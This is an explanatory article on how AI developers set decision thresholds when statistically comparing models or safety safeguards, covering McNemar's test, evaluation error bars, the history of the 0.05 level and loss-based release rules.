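# Choosing decision thresholds for statistical comparisons between AI models and safety mitigations

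## How a significance test compares two models or safeguards

A significance test is a way to judge whether an observed difference is larger than chance would readily produce. AI developers use such tests to compare two language models, or two versions of a safeguard, on the same test data. A safeguard, or mitigation, is anything a developer adds to a model to reduce harm, such as a filter on incoming prompts or an extra round of training. Every test set is finite, so a candidate (the model or safeguard that may come into use) can outscore the incumbent (the one now in use) by luck. The developer therefore needs a decision threshold, a rule for how strong the evidence must be before the candidate replaces the incumbent. Most published comparisons use the conventional scientific threshold, a significance level of 0.05. A developer can instead use decision theory to calculate the threshold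 from the losses that the two possible mistakes would cause.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer runs an incumbent and a candidate safeguard against the same 1,600 adversarial prompts, meaning prompts that people have written to extract harmful answers. The incumbent lets 160 attacks through and the candidate 144. The attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer, falls from 10% to 9%. Prompt by prompt, the results look like this:

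| | Attack beats candidate | Candidate blocks attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack beats incumbent | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Incumbent blocks attack | 74 | 1,366 | 1,440 |
| Total | 144 | 1,456 | 1,600 |

The 70 prompts that beat both safeguards and the 1,366 that beat neither don't favour either safeguard, so only the 164 that beat exactly one matter to the comparison. Quinn McNemar made this point about paired proportions in general in 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026), applies McNemar's test to language models to test whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. The same formulas apply equally well to safeguards.

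Each prompt gets a score of +1 if it beats only the incumbent, −1 if it beats only the candidate, and 0 otherwise. The estimated improvement is the average score, (90 − 74) / 1,600 = 0.01, or one percentage point. The variance of a single score is the share of prompts with nonzero scores minus the square of the average score, or 164/1,600 − 0.01² = 0.1024. Its square root, 0.32, is the typical spread of one prompt's score. Dividing 0.32 by √1,600 = 40 gives a standard error of 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample of this size and the true value.

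The estimate is therefore 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 standard errors above zero, a ratio called z. On the normal (bell-shaped) curve, 10.6% of the area lies above 1.25, so the p-value is 0.106. The exact test that Kübler and colleagues recommend treats the 164 disagreements as tosses of a fair coin and calculates the chance of 90 or more heads. This chance is about 0.12, slightly higher than 0.106 because the smooth curve only approximates whole counts.

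### What the p-value means

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test may reject, here that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the two safeguards were equally good and the developer repeated the comparison many times on fresh sets of 1,600 prompts, roughly one comparison in nine would favour the candidate by a point or more. This calculation is one-sided because it counts only results in the candidate's favour. A two-sided test also counts equally large results in the other direction, so its p-value would be twice as large, at 0.21.

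The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the significance level, alpha. With alpha at 0.05, z has to be at least 1.645, which requires an observed improvement of about 1.3 points, more than the candidate achieved.

A test can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which leads the developer to adopt a candidate that is no better. A Type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which leads the developer to pass over a real improvement. Alpha caps the Type I error rate. The Type II error rate, beta, depends on the size of the real improvement, and power is one minus beta. If the candidate lowers the attack success rate by two points, a test on 1,600 prompts at alpha 0.05 has a power of about 80%. If it lowers the rate by only one point, the power is about 35%, and the developer would need about 6,300 prompts to raise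 it to 80%. A p-value above 0.05 is therefore poor evidence that the candidate is useless, because a candidate with a real one-point advantage would fail to reach significance in about two out of three tests on 1,600 prompts.

A confidence interval shows the same uncertainty in percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.6 to 2.6 points. Intervals made this way contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated samples. This one includes a slight worsening, no change, and a fall of a quarter in the attack success rate.

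The probability that a candidate is no better depends on how plausible that was before the test and on what the alternative predicts, as well as on the data. People often misread a p-value of 0.106 as a 10.6% probability that the candidate is no better. Suppose that candidates of this kind either change nothing or lower the attack success rate by exactly two points, and that the developer thinks the two equally likely before the test. The observed drop of one point is halfway between zero and two, so it is equally probable under both possibilities and leaves the odds unchanged. The probability that the candidate is no better is therefore 50%, although the p-value is 0.106. If nine in ten such candidates had been useless in the past, the probability would be 90%, with the same data and the same p-value.

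A p-value also does not measure the size or value of an improvement. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for evaluating AI systems in software engineering, warns that very small differences become statistically significant once the sample is large enough. With a million prompts, a safeguard that stopped one more attack in a thousand could easily pass a test at the 0.05 threshold.

### Losses

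Decision theorists represent the value of outcomes with a loss function, which measures how bad each action is in each possible state of the world. The developer can adopt the candidate or keep the incumbent, and in the simplest version there are two states: the candidate is better, or it is not. The right action in each state has zero loss, and the two wrong actions can have different losses, measured in money, harm to users or any other unit the developer chooses. The expected loss of a decision rule is its average loss, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

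The loss ratio is the harm from wrongly adopting the candidate divided by the harm from wrongly keeping the incumbent, so a ratio of 10 means a wrong adoption is ten times as bad. The ratio matters because, on a fixed set of prompts, lowering the rate of one error raises the rate of the other. If the true improvement is two points, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.106 cuts the Type II error rate from about 20% to about 11%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the loss ratio and on how likely the candidate is to be a real improvement.

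### Getting the standard error right

Any threshold, conventional or calculated, is only as reliable as the standard error used to compute z. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the main corrections to the standard error for language model evaluations, all of which have long been familiar in other sciences.

Pairing is the easiest way to reduce the standard error. If the developer had ignored that both safeguards faced the same prompts and combined their separate standard errors, the standard error of the difference would have been 1.04 points instead of 0.8, and the p-value would have been 0.17. Pairing helps because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 in the question scores of frontier models;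 in the example the correlation is 0.4. Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

Clustering, by contrast, increases the standard error. Test items often come in families, such as several questions about one passage or many rewordings of one attack, and a family of ten carries less information than ten unrelated items. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. If the 1,600 prompts were variants of a few hundred attack templates and the standard error doubled as a result, the p-value would rise to 0.27. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four gaps were too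 small for a benchmark of that size to detect reliably (alpha 0.05, two-sided, with 80% power), and this rose to six when he treated each subject as a cluster.

A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the random selection of test questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired comparison, by 8 points in a paired one, and by only 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison that averages repeated answers. The tester has to average the answers to each question before running the significance test. Miller points out that counting every repeated answer as a new question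 breaks the assumption of independent draws, so 400 prompts run four times can't be treated as 1,600 prompts.

Safety tests have another source of error because an AI model often judges whether an answer is harmful. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) scored 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark with a panel of three judge models. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, more than any other single source. In his safety and political-ideology tests, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. These figures are for average scores, and some of a judge's bias should cancel when the same judge scores both safeguards, but not all of it will if the candidate changes the style of the answers and the judge is sensitive to style.

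The result of a significance test can also depend on which kind of accuracy the developer wants to compare. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions the test happens to contain. Keller and colleagues ran 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

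In the safeguard comparison, the developer presumably cares about future attacks, and for those the standard error of 0.8 points is the relevant figure. If only these 1,600 prompts mattered and each safeguard always responded to them in the same way, the fall from 160 to 144 would need no test. The standard error covers only new prompts from the same kind of source. No standard error accounts for attackers who study the new safeguard and change their methods.

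In its report, NIST favours a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. It gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a related statistical framework called *HiBayES*. It is designed for data with several layers, such as repeated attempts within tasks within subject areas, where simple tests on averaged scores can mislead. It is meant especially for small samples, since a single attempt at a complex task can cost hundreds of dollars. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a probability distribution for the difference between two models, which supports the kind of statement that people wrongly read into a p-value. In a comparison of two models, it produced differences similar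 to those from conventional tests.

### How evaluators use 0.05 now

Kübler and colleagues use a 5% significance level because many papers do. They write that there is "no deeper meaning" to the figure and decline to recommend it for general use. Others use 5% without comment.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a software library for such comparisons and tries it on a published table of nine models from 2024, scored on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions across many academic subjects. Nine models make 36 pairs, and with that many tests some will pass at 0.05 by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that even with four models and six pairs, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 26%. Chandrahas therefore used Holm's correction, which raises the p-values to allow for the number of tests. Three of the eight gaps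 between neighbours in the ranking were then not significant at 0.05. All three had a corrected p-value of 0.065, so all eight gaps would have passed at 0.10. Chandrahas had only overall scores and so could not pair the models' results by question. A paired test might well have found fewer non-significant gaps.

Sometimes the result depends on which version of a test is used. Kotawala describes two models 0.46 points apart on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. At a threshold of 0.05, the difference is significant under one standard version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054).

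A non-significant result doesn't show that a safeguard has no side effects, especially when the test used little data. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built protective software for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and tested it on five models in three settings. Attack success fell significantly (p < 0.05, two-sided) in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, the unprotected model already resisted nearly every attack, so there was little room to improve. The share of harmless tasks that agents completed also fell, from 83.1% to 79.8% on average. Li and colleagues describe this drop as within sampling noise for each combination, because the confidence intervals with and without the protection overlapped every time. But each combination had 70 attack tasks and only 30 harmless ones, so a single harmless task changed the completion rate by more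 than three percentage points. A test that small would usually miss a drop of the average size they found.

In the invented example, a developer who follows the 0.05 convention keeps the incumbent because the p-value of 0.106 is above the threshold, even though the best single estimate is that the candidate would stop ten more attacks in every thousand. The calculation uses the results from 1,600 prompts. It leaves out how much harm a successful attack does, the cost of installing a safeguard that turns out to be no better, and how often candidates of this kind have worked before, all of which bear on whether the developer should switch.

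## Where the 0.05 level came from and how it has been challenged

The 0.05 level dates from the 1920s, when the British statistician Ronald Fisher recommended it to experimenters as a convenient limit. He did not derive it from the consequences of error, although a brewer had argued twenty years earlier that the certainty a test must reach depends on what is at stake. Other statisticians later worked out how to include those consequences in the theory of testing, but textbook writers merged the rival theories into one procedure with a fixed 5% level. Since 2016, several groups of researchers have tried to change or abolish that level.

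### Practice before Fisher

Significance tests are older than the 0.05 level. In 1885 the economist Francis Edgeworth judged differences against a limit of twice the "modulus", an old measure of spread equal to about 1.41 standard deviations. That limit is 2.83 standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference larger than this, in either direction, about once in 200 trials. Supporters of a stricter level have since claimed him as a forerunner, for example in the blog post *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI*.

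By the early twentieth century, researchers usually reported a probable error, the distance from the centre of the normal curve that half of all deviations exceed, which is about two-thirds of a standard error. Many treated a difference of three probable errors as significant, or 2.02 standard errors, which gives a two-sided level of 0.043. Others were stricter. According to Ziliak (2011), in *W.S. Gosset and Some Neglected Concepts in Experimental Statistics*, Karl Pearson, the leading British statistician of the time, called a result "definitely significant" when it exceeded three standard deviations, a two-sided level of about 0.003.

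### Gosset and the stakes of an experiment

William Gosset, who published under the name "Student", worked for the Guinness brewery in Dublin and tested barley, malt and hops using very small samples. Gosset (1904), in *The Application of the "Law of Error" to the Work of the Brewery*, told the company's board that many of its experiments led to conclusions that were "probable but not certain". He wrote that the odds to require depend on how accurate the experiment can be and how important the issues are.

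One of Gosset's examples concerned malt extract, whose sugar content affects the strength of the beer, how long it keeps and how much tax the brewery pays. He suggested that an estimate should fall within half a degree of the true value with odds of 10 to 1. Ziliak reports from the brewery's archives that Gosset calculated odds of 4 to 1 with two measurements, 7 to 1 with three and 12 to 1 with four, so the brewery needed four.

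Gosset had hoped that mathematicians already had a conventional level for such work, and the board arranged for him to consult Karl Pearson. In a 1905 letter to Pearson, he gave up the idea of a conventional level and wrote that the certainty to aim at "must depend on the pecuniary advantage" of acting on the result, compared with the extra cost of the new method and the cost of each experiment. An AI developer could similarly compare the harm that the candidate would prevent with the cost of running it and the cost of the test. Gosset did not give a formula for turning these quantities into a level.

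### Fisher's one in twenty

Fisher (1925) gave his reasons for the 5% level in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, a textbook for experimenters. On the normal curve, 5% of deviations are more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre. Because 1.96 is nearly 2, "it is convenient to take this point as a limit". He pointed out that two standard errors were practically the same as three probable errors, so readers used to the older limit would barely have to change it. He added that a researcher who used two standard errors as the limit would follow up a false lead only once in 22 trials.

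Fisher's 5% counts deviations in both directions, so it is equivalent to a one-sided level of 2.5%. In the safeguard example, the candidate would need to improve by about 1.6 points to pass, instead of the 1.3 points that a one-sided 5% test requires. Two developers who both say they use 0.05 may therefore be using different thresholds.

Even in 1925, Fisher treated the 0.05 level as a convention rather than a sharp boundary between truth and error. American Scientist's *In Defense of R. A. Fisher* quotes his comments on another table in the book. He wrote that a p-value between 0.1 and 0.9 gave no reason to suspect the hypothesis, that one below 0.02 was a strong indication against it, and that a researcher who drew "a conventional line at .05" would not often go astray.

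Fisher developed the argument the following year in an article on agricultural trials, *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). Suppose that an acre treated with manure yields 10% more than a similar acre without it. Speed (1990), in his *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, explains that a farmer would need about 500 years of records to learn from them alone how large a difference chance produces once in twenty years, but that ten years are enough with statistical theory. If those ten years give a standard error of 3%, the once-in-twenty limit is about 6.7%, and the 10% difference exceeds it.

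Fisher wrote in the same article that anyone who found one in twenty too lenient could use one in fifty or one in a hundred. He preferred 5% and ignored every result that fell short of it. One passing result was not enough for a discovery, because he regarded a fact as established only if a properly designed experiment "rarely fails to give this level of significance". *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) concludes from this that Fisher meant the level as a filter for discarding weak experiments. A lenient filter makes sense when the only consequence of a false lead is another season's trial. A developer who adopts a safeguard after a single comparison at 0.05 is using Fisher's level without the repetition he relied on.

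Fisher called the level "arbitrary, but convenient" in 1929, and by 1956 he had rejected the idea of a universal one. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference* he wrote that no scientist rejects hypotheses at the same fixed level from year to year and in all circumstances, and that a scientist instead considers each case in the light of the evidence and his own ideas. Ziliak, a strong supporter of Gosset, accuses Fisher of deliberately removing the economics from Gosset's methods. Whatever Fisher's motives, he still left the level to scientific judgement in his later work, whereas Gosset based it on a comparison of costs.

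### Neyman and Pearson's two errors

Fisher's tests had a null hypothesis but no stated alternative. Jerzy Neyman, a Polish mathematician, and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, thought this left researchers with no logical reason to choose one test over another. *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) starts from a disagreement between two French mathematicians. Joseph Bertrand doubted that any calculation could show that something other than chance had grouped certain stars closely together in the sky. Émile Borel thought such tests could work if the tester chose the right feature of the data.

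Neyman and Pearson agreed with each of them in part. They accepted that no test based on probability alone can provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true, but said a tester can still follow a "rule of behaviour" that seldom leads to mistakes in the long run. Their example rule rejects true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times, which is stricter than Fisher's 5%.

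Limiting Type I errors is easy. A developer who ignored the data and adopted the candidate whenever a twenty-sided die showed a 1 would have a Type I error rate of exactly 5%. This rule is useless because the developer would also adopt an excellent candidate only 5% of the time. To find this flaw, the developer has to specify an alternative, such as a two-point fall in the attack success rate, and work out how often the rule would detect it.

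Neyman and Pearson studied tests in which the null hypothesis and the alternative each give a definite probability to every possible result. They proved that if the tester rejects the null when the data are at least k times as probable under the alternative as under the null, no other rule with the same Type I error rate has more power. In the safeguard example, with a two-point improvement as the alternative, a one-sided level of 0.05 corresponds to a k of about 2.7. The proof doesn't determine k. A higher k means fewer Type I errors and more Type II errors.

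Neyman and Pearson illustrated this choice with Laplace's problem of how many judges must vote for conviction before a court convicts. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on how dangerous released criminals are, and on current ethical views. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". Neyman (1957) still held this view a quarter of a century later, when he described the significance level as "totally at the disposal of the experimenter". He did assume that Type I errors matter more, which is why testers fix that rate first and accept the resulting Type II error rate. A developer can't always assume this, because passing over a better safeguard may be the worse mistake if the current one lets dangerous attacks through.

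### The gap left for judgement

In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, Egon Pearson (1962) wrote that he and Neyman had known that decisions must take account of "utilities", the values of the possible outcomes, and that inferences must use prior information. They concluded that people could so rarely put reliable numbers on either that their theory had to leave both out. They therefore left the significance level, the size of a worthwhile effect and the balance of utilities to personal judgement.

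Pearson took this example from the American statistician Leonard Savage. King Hiero suspects his goldsmiths of adulterating a crown, and Archimedes tests it by weighing it in air and in water. The king will hang the goldsmiths if the odds of guilt reach 10 to 1. If he starts out thinking that cheating is four times as likely as honesty, Pearson calculated that the threshold for hanging is a two-sided significance level of 1.5% under one set of assumptions about how they would cheat. If the king starts out thinking that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and expects any cheating to be on a large scale, the threshold is 0.07%, which is about twenty times stricter even though the weighings and the required odds are the same.

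A harsher king might hang the goldsmiths unless the odds of innocence were at least 10 to 1. In four of Pearson's six cases, this king would hang them whatever the weighings showed. Pearson left open whether such a model is impossible to use in practice, because it needs numbers that "do not really exist", or valuable, because it makes the king face questions he would otherwise have missed. The same doubt applies to any threshold a developer calculates from losses, since the threshold is only as good as the loss estimates.

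### Wald's loss function

In a 1939 paper and his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, used a loss function to represent the consequences of errors. Every decision rule then has an expected loss in each possible state of the world. If the probabilities of those states are unknown, the decision-maker can use Wald's minimax principle and choose the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

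*The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) gives the standard illustration, in which a lamp manufacturer tests 25 lamps from a batch before deciding whether to sell it. A good batch has 4% defective lamps and a bad one has 10%. Birnbaum's sample rule is to sell the batch if fewer than three of the tested lamps are defective. The table compares the error rates of this rule and two stricter ones, calculated from the binomial distribution.

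| Sell the batch if the sample has | Chance of withholding a good batch | Chance of selling a bad batch |
|---|---|---|
| No defective lamps | 64% | 7% |
| At most one | 26% | 27% |
| At most two | 8% | 54% |

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the minimax choice among these rules is to allow one defective lamp, because the higher of its two error rates is 27%, compared with 64% and 54% for the others. If selling a bad batch instead costs ten times as much as withholding a good one, the minimax choice is to sell only if the sample has no defective lamps. Counting the loss from a withheld good batch as 1, the worst expected losses from top to bottom are 0.72, 2.7 and 5.4. The null hypothesis here is that the batch is good, and this rule rejects it 64% of the time when it is true, but a manufacturer who insisted on a 5% level would sell most of the bad batches.

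Minimax is a cautious principle, and a manufacturer who knows how often bad batches occur can do better by weighting the losses accordingly. With either method, the losses help determine the significance level, as Gosset had wanted.

### Fisher's objection

Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, complained that Wald's followers treated tests of significance as "some kind of acceptance procedure", like the inspection of factory batches, which he thought was the wrong model for science. He attacked three ideas. The first was repeated sampling from the same population, since a scientist, unlike a factory that inspects batch after batch, usually has one set of data and only imagines the repetitions. The second was the Type II error, which Fisher considered meaningless in a test that never proves the null hypothesis. The third was Neyman's phrase "inductive behaviour",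 because Fisher believed that scientists draw conclusions for others to use and do not merely choose actions. They cannot foresee all the uses of a discovery, so they cannot measure the harm an error would do.

Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, replied that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires alternative hypotheses and both kinds of error. He added that the idea of a cost function for mistaken judgements apparently went back to Laplace and Gauss, so it was not a recent industrial invention. Pearson denied that the theory had begun as a reinterpretation of Fisher in commercial terms, and joked that no Russian ideas about technology and five-year plans had descended on British soil. But he did not fully share Neyman's view of what tests are for. According to *Egon Pearson's Heresy* (2017), he allowed in a letter to Birnbaum that the theory had both a behavioural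 and an evidential interpretation.

Birnbaum made that distinction precise. The lamp manufacturer decides *to* do something. A geneticist who reports that two genes lie on the same chromosome decides *that* something is true, or at least that the evidence for it is strong, and other researchers may use the finding in ways the geneticist never considered. Fisher's objection is much stronger for the geneticist than for the manufacturer. Replacing a safeguard is mostly like the manufacturer's decision, because the developer is choosing between two actions and can at least list their main consequences. If the developer also publishes a claim that the new method makes models safer in general, that claim is more like the geneticist's.

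### How the level became fixed

Textbook writers and teachers taught parts of both theories but not the disagreement between them. Students learned from Fisher to test a null hypothesis with no stated alternative, and from Neyman and Pearson to speak of error rates and of rejecting or accepting hypotheses. Their teachers and textbooks often left out Fisher's insistence on repeated experiments and the instruction to balance the two types of error case by case. Printed tables made a few standard levels easy to use, and 5% became the default.

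Gigerenzer (2004), in *Mindless statistics*, describes a "null ritual" in which researchers set up a null hypothesis without specifying an alternative, reject it at the 5% level, take the rejection as support for their own hypothesis, and always follow this same procedure. Cohen (1994), in *The earth is round*, describes the logic behind it as "a mishmash of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson", combined with the common mistake of reading the significance level as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

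The mixture also blurs the difference between a p-value and a significance level. Fisher used the p-value to measure the evidence in one experiment, while Neyman and Pearson's significance level, alpha, is the long-run Type I error rate of a rule that the tester fixes beforehand. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003) insist that this distinction is "no semantic quibble". A developer who chooses an alpha of 0.05 and then obtains a p-value of 0.01 has used a rule with a Type I error rate of 5%, not 1%.

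### The reform proposals

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published a statement on p-values, produced with the help of more than two dozen experts. It was responding to the replication crisis, in which many published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* recounts the ASA's warning that using p ≤ 0.05 as "a license for making a claim of a scientific finding" distorts science. The ASA also advised against basing business or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The statement did not propose a replacement for 0.05, and it remains the association's official position.

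Critics have since argued that 0.05 is too lax, that no single level suits every case, and that researchers should not base decisions on a threshold at all. People often conflate these three claims.

Daniel Benjamin and more than 70 colleagues argued in *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018) that 0.05 is too lax for claims of new discoveries and that the default should be 0.005. They based this argument on the small share of tested hypotheses that are true in some fields. Suppose 1,100 candidate safeguards include 100 real improvements, and the test has 80% power. At a level of 0.05, 80 real improvements and 50 useless candidates pass, so 38% of the apparent successes are false. At 0.005, with the same power, only five useless candidates pass, and 6% of the apparent successes are false. Benjamin and colleagues also calculated that a two-sided p-value of exactly 0.05 raises the odds of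 a real effect by a factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4 under reasonable assumptions.

Keeping power at 80% takes about 70% more data at the 0.005 level than at 0.05. Without extra data, a developer with 1,600 prompts would have a 38% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at a two-sided level of 0.005, compared with 71% at 0.05. Whether the stricter level is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to miss a real improvement, which the proposal was not meant to address. Benjamin and colleagues presented 0.005 as a standard of evidence for new discoveries, explicitly not for policy action, so their argument does not show that a developer should demand 0.005 before replacing a safeguard. Their proposal still has supporters but has not become the general default.

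In *Justify Your Alpha* (2018), Daniël Lakens and more than 80 colleagues replied that a new universal level would repeat the mistake of setting one level for every study. They recommended that researchers choose a level for each study, give their reasons before collecting the data, and stop using the label "statistically significant". A single level can fail when the sample is large. With 6,400 prompts instead of 1,600, the standard error in the safeguard example would fall to 0.4 points, and an observed improvement of 0.66 points would pass a one-sided test at 0.05. If the only possibilities were no improvement and a two-point improvement, that result would be much stronger evidence for no improvement, yet the developer would adopt the candidate.

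Researchers who set their own level could choose whichever one gives the answer they want, so Lakens and colleagues asked them to justify it in advance. Researchers have since developed ways to calculate a level from how serious a false positive and a false negative would be, but many still use 5% without giving a reason. In March 2011, as Ziliak notes, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a bright-line rule for statistical significance. The case concerned reports that a cold remedy had damaged people's sense of smell, and the court held that such reports can matter to investors even when they are not statistically significant.

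The most radical critics want to remove the threshold. Blakeley McShane, Andrew Gelman and three colleagues argued in *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019) that a cut-off turns continuous evidence into a false yes or no. They wanted researchers to treat the p-value as one factor among several, including earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, data quality, and real-world costs and benefits. More than 800 researchers signed a similar appeal in *Nature* that year. In an editorial in an ASA journal, the association's executive director, Ronald Wasserstein, and his co-authors told researchers to stop saying "statistically significant".

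Opponents worried about what would replace the rule. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in 2019 that without criteria set beforehand, researchers could present almost any result as a success. Some evidence supports this concern. The journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned significance tests in 2015, and Ronald Fricker and colleagues found that several articles it published the following year drew conclusions that went further than the data supported. This evidence is limited because it comes from one journal, and because the ban also removed confidence intervals, which most reformers would keep. Most journals still accept significance tests.

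A developer who must choose between two safeguards cannot avoid using some threshold, because some results will lead to adoption and others will not. McShane and colleagues would have the developer weigh costs, benefits and probabilities directly. But if the developer settles those weights before the test, they determine which results are good enough, which amounts to setting a threshold. For decisions of this kind, the case against thresholds therefore applies only to those that ignore the consequences.

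An ASA task force came to a similar conclusion in 2021. The association's president had appointed it partly because readers might mistake the 2019 editorial for official policy. Its members defended p-values and significance tests as useful when applied properly, and said that thresholds help when someone has to act. They advised defining any such threshold explicitly, based on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision.

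## Stating the decision, the fallback and the two possible errors

To base a threshold on consequences, a developer first has to write down which actions are available, what to do if the evidence is insufficient, and who is worse off after each kind of mistake. This requires no calculation, but without it nobody can tell what a "not significant" result implies for the decision.

### Actions, victims and the fallback

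A significance test has two outcomes, but the developer usually has at least four options: adopt the candidate for everyone, keep the incumbent, restrict the change to some users or topics, or test further. The table lists these options for the safeguard example, assuming the candidate costs more to run and refuses somewhat more harmless prompts.

| Action | If the candidate is better | If the candidate is no better |
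|---|---|---|
| Adopt for all traffic | Correct | Users put up with extra refusals and the developer pays more, yet just as many attacks succeed |
| Keep the incumbent | Attackers obtain harmful answers that the candidate would have blocked, and other people suffer the results | Correct |
| Use the candidate only on high-risk topics | Attackers still succeed on other topics | Only people who ask about those topics face extra refusals |
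| Test further | Attackers keep succeeding until the test ends | The developer pays for the test |

The two errors harm different people, which the terms "Type I error" and "Type II error" don't show. Wrongly adopting the candidate mostly harms the developer's own users, whose legitimate questions go unanswered. If the developer wrongly keeps the incumbent, most of the people harmed are strangers, the victims of successful attackers. Adopting a candidate that is actually worse than the incumbent would harm both groups. The developer needs to know who would be harmed before it can judge how large the losses are.

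The developer also needs a fallback, the action it will take if the evidence is inconclusive. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) uses the incumbent, the model already in use. If a candidate fails the final test, the developer keeps running the incumbent unchanged, so this fallback never breaches a limit on how much worse the new model may be. A developer who then wants to adjust the candidate and try again needs fresh test data or a retesting plan fixed in advance. In the paper's simulation, a search through 100 harmful candidates without correcting for the number of attempts ended in a harmful release 97.5% of the time.

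Keeping the incumbent is not always safe. If attackers have just published a method that defeats the current safeguard, it may be better to restrict access to the model until the test is finished. A developer deciding whether to release a new capability has no incumbent, so its fallback might be to give access only to vetted users.

### Whom alpha protects

In a significance test, the null hypothesis determines the fallback, because the tester acts as though it were true until the data reject it. Alpha sets a guaranteed limit on the risk of wrongly abandoning the fallback, which protects the people whom that mistake would harm. Anyone who would be harmed by wrongly keeping the fallback has to rely on the power of the test.

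The null hypothesis in the safeguard example has so far been that the candidate is no better. This choice protects users from pointless refusals and the developer from a pointless expense. Suppose the developer instead takes as its null hypothesis that the candidate lowers the attack success rate by at least two points, and adopts the candidate unless it can reject that hypothesis. The observed improvement of one point is 1.25 standard errors from both zero and two, so the p-value is again 0.106. At an alpha of 0.05, the developer can't reject this null hypothesis either, so it adopts the candidate.

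The data, alpha and p-value are unchanged, but the decision is the opposite. Alpha now protects potential victims of attacks, because if a candidate really is two points better, the developer will pass it over no more than 5% of the time.

By convention, the null hypothesis is that there is no difference. This suits a scientist who is mainly worried about announcing a false discovery. A developer should instead choose the null hypothesis so that the Type I error is the worse of the two mistakes.

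### Three release rules

The same problem arises when a developer checks that an update has not made something worse. Let D be the true change on a metric where higher is better, D̂ the estimated change, σ its standard error, and ε the tolerance, which is the largest worsening the developer will accept and which it fixes before the test. Zhang and colleagues compare three rules, shown here with the multiplier for a one-sided 5% level:

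- Point estimate: release if D̂ ≥ −ε.
- No detected harm: release if D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε.
- Non-inferiority: release if D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε.

Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer blocks an update only if even an optimistic reading of the data puts it beyond the tolerance. The null hypothesis is that the update is acceptable, so alpha limits how often the developer blocks an acceptable update. Under the non-inferiority rule, the developer releases an update only if even a pessimistic reading puts it within the tolerance. The null hypothesis is then that the update is unacceptable, so alpha limits how often the developer releases an unacceptable update.

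In Zhang and colleagues' example, an update lowers a score by 0.20, well beyond the tolerance of 0.05, and the estimate is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.10. The developer releases this unacceptable update with probability 0.558 under the no-detected-harm rule and 0.00083 under the non-inferiority rule. The table adds results for the point-estimate rule and two other standard errors, calculated with the same formulas.

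| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.000002 |
| 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.558 | 0.00083 |
| 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.815 | 0.0083 |

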